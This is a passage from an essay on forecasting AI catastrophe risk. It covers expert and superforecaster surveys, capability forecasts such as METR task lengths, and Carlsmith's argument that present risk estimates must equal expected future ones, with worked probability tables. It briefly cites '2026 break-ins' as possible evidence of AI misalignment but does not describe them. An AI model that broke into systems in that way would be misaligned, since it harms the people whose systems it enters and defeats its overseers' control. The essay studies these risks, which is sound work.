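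Most of those sixty years are not evidence against Good, because he described what would follow once such a machine existed. *AI 2027*, one of the main forecasts El Louadi criticizes, placed the decisive steps in 2027 or later.

Some of his evidence has also dated quickly. He argues that progress was slowing because the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. He also wrote that people had originated every major advance in AI design. That may still be true, but within months Claude was writing almost all the research code for Leike's team at Anthropic.

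The pessimists can reply that their predictions about AI's abilities and behaviour came true, often early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

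Predictions of misbehaviour have done well too. In the 2023 study, the worried camp gave a 40% chance to an event labelled "evidence of misalignment" by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 1%. If the break-ins of 2026 meet the detailed terms of that question, the worried camp will have made the better forecast, giving the event 40 times the probability that the sceptics did.

This reply is right about capability and misbehaviour, but a catastrophe requires a further step from there to great harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist gave a 60% chance to AI reaching some dangerous level of ability by 2026, and a 30% chance to a catastrophe by the end of that year if it did. A sceptic gave 20% and 2%. AI reaches that level and no catastrophe follows:

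| View | AI reaches the level | No catastrophe, if it does | Probability of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 98% | 20% |
| Fast progress, low danger | 60% | 98% | 59% |

The pessimist beats the sceptic by about 2 to 1 despite the quiet years, because the sceptic was so wrong about progress. But the third view, which combines the pessimist's forecast of progress with the sceptic's forecast of harm, beats both. People who were right about capability should therefore get credit for their next capability forecast, but not automatically for their forecast of disaster.

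The third view's lead over the pessimist's is only 1.4 to 1, and it would shrink if AI had reached the dangerous level only a few months ago.

### Carlsmith's predictable updating

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people become more worried each time a better model appears, even when they had expected the improvement. He argues that they should have been more worried already. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a coming model will be alarmingly capable. If it is, they will put the chance of disaster at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Someone who says 10% today but thinks the model will probably move them to 50% is contradicting themselves.

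A person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by probability. Carlsmith points out that they can still predict which way their opinion will probably change, which people sometimes miss. The person at 42%, for example, has an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%.

A person's current risk estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, which limits how likely they can think a large increase is. If an estimate p has probability q of later being at least x times as high, that average is at least q × x × p, so q can be no more than 1/x. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10% or higher.

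Carlsmith broke this rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together, these imply a risk of about 8% once such AI exists. He realised that facing such AI would frighten him far more than an 8% risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He now says the 5% was too low.

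The argument assumes that the later fear will be reasonable. A nervous passenger knows that a crash will seem more likely once they board the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate of the risk before leaving home. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more evidence by then. A sceptic who thinks the alarm over each new model is just nerves can consistently reject this assumption.

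Forecasts from the tournament illustrate the rule. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human workers, arrived by 2070. These figures are consistent only if they gave AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance to AGI before 2100 and, if it came, even odds that it would come by 2047. That implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Someone who still put the risk at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070 should have raised their overall estimate to at least 0.4%, even though no catastrophe had happened. This is only a rough check, because the two surveys defined AGI differently and group medians need not obey the rule exactly.

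### Can people expect to be reassured?

The same rule applies to reassurance, so it is inconsistent to expect to feel safer whatever happens. But a person can, and often should, expect to feel safer if no catastrophe happens.

The institute's survey of May and June 2026, for example, asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, a higher damage threshold than California's $1 billion. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050. If it happened, experts saw a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. That works out to roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035.

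An expert with these views should lower the 62% to 55% if there is no such event by 2031, and to 45% if there is none by 2035. The expert can work out these figures today but should not adopt the 45% yet, because there is still a 31% chance that the event happens by 2035, and 0.31 × 100% + 0.69 × 45% is about 62%.

However, the limit applies to large proportional rises in a probability, not to large falls. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% can have at most a 10% chance of a tenfold rise, but can be almost certain of a tenfold fall. If the risk ends at a known date, there is a 99% chance that their estimate will drop to zero. They can therefore expect their estimate to fall slowly for years without having any reason to be less worried now. For someone at 90%, the limit applies to the 10% chance they give a good outcome, which should have at most a one-in-five chance of ever rising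 to 50%. If they expect that a few years of good safety results will probably bring them to even odds, they are too pessimistic today.

Someone who thinks that powerful AI will probably arrive, and will probably turn out to be safe, should expect to become more worried first and calmer later. Carlsmith uses the example of a car journey that might be cancelled. The chance of an accident that day rises as the departure time approaches without a cancellation, then falls with each mile driven safely. The quiet years before powerful AI arrives are like the hours before departure, so they give this person little reason to worry less.

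Carlsmith also applies this rule to pessimists: anyone who became more worried because of the 2026 break-ins should have been reassured if an equally thorough search had found none.

How people respond to AI risk can also be reassuring. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the 2023 study, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4 was released.

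### How estimates had moved by 2026

The institute has now asked two panels, nearly four years apart, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
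| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold even though about half of the period had already passed safely. Their figures for 2050 and 2100 rose much less. The panels did not have all the same members, so part of the change may reflect who answered.

It is harder to say which way the experts have moved, because the 2026 figures depend on how fast AI improves. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the experts' long-run estimates are close to those of 2022. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and their estimates are far lower. An expert who gives each scenario a 50% chance should put the risk by 2100 at about 6%, half the 2022 median. The lower figure could mean that experts have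 become less worried, or only that a different group of experts was surveyed.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a huge one could happen.

Expectations of AI's importance have risen. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the same people to rate AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A larger effect need not be harmful, and nearly 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

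Forecasters also watch one another, which makes it harder to interpret a change when their estimates move together. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance, but said it would raise their own median estimate to 1%, about ten times its level at the time. That is sensible if the others have found new evidence, but if they are partly following each other, a hundred people changing their estimates may reflect only a few people's reading of the same events.
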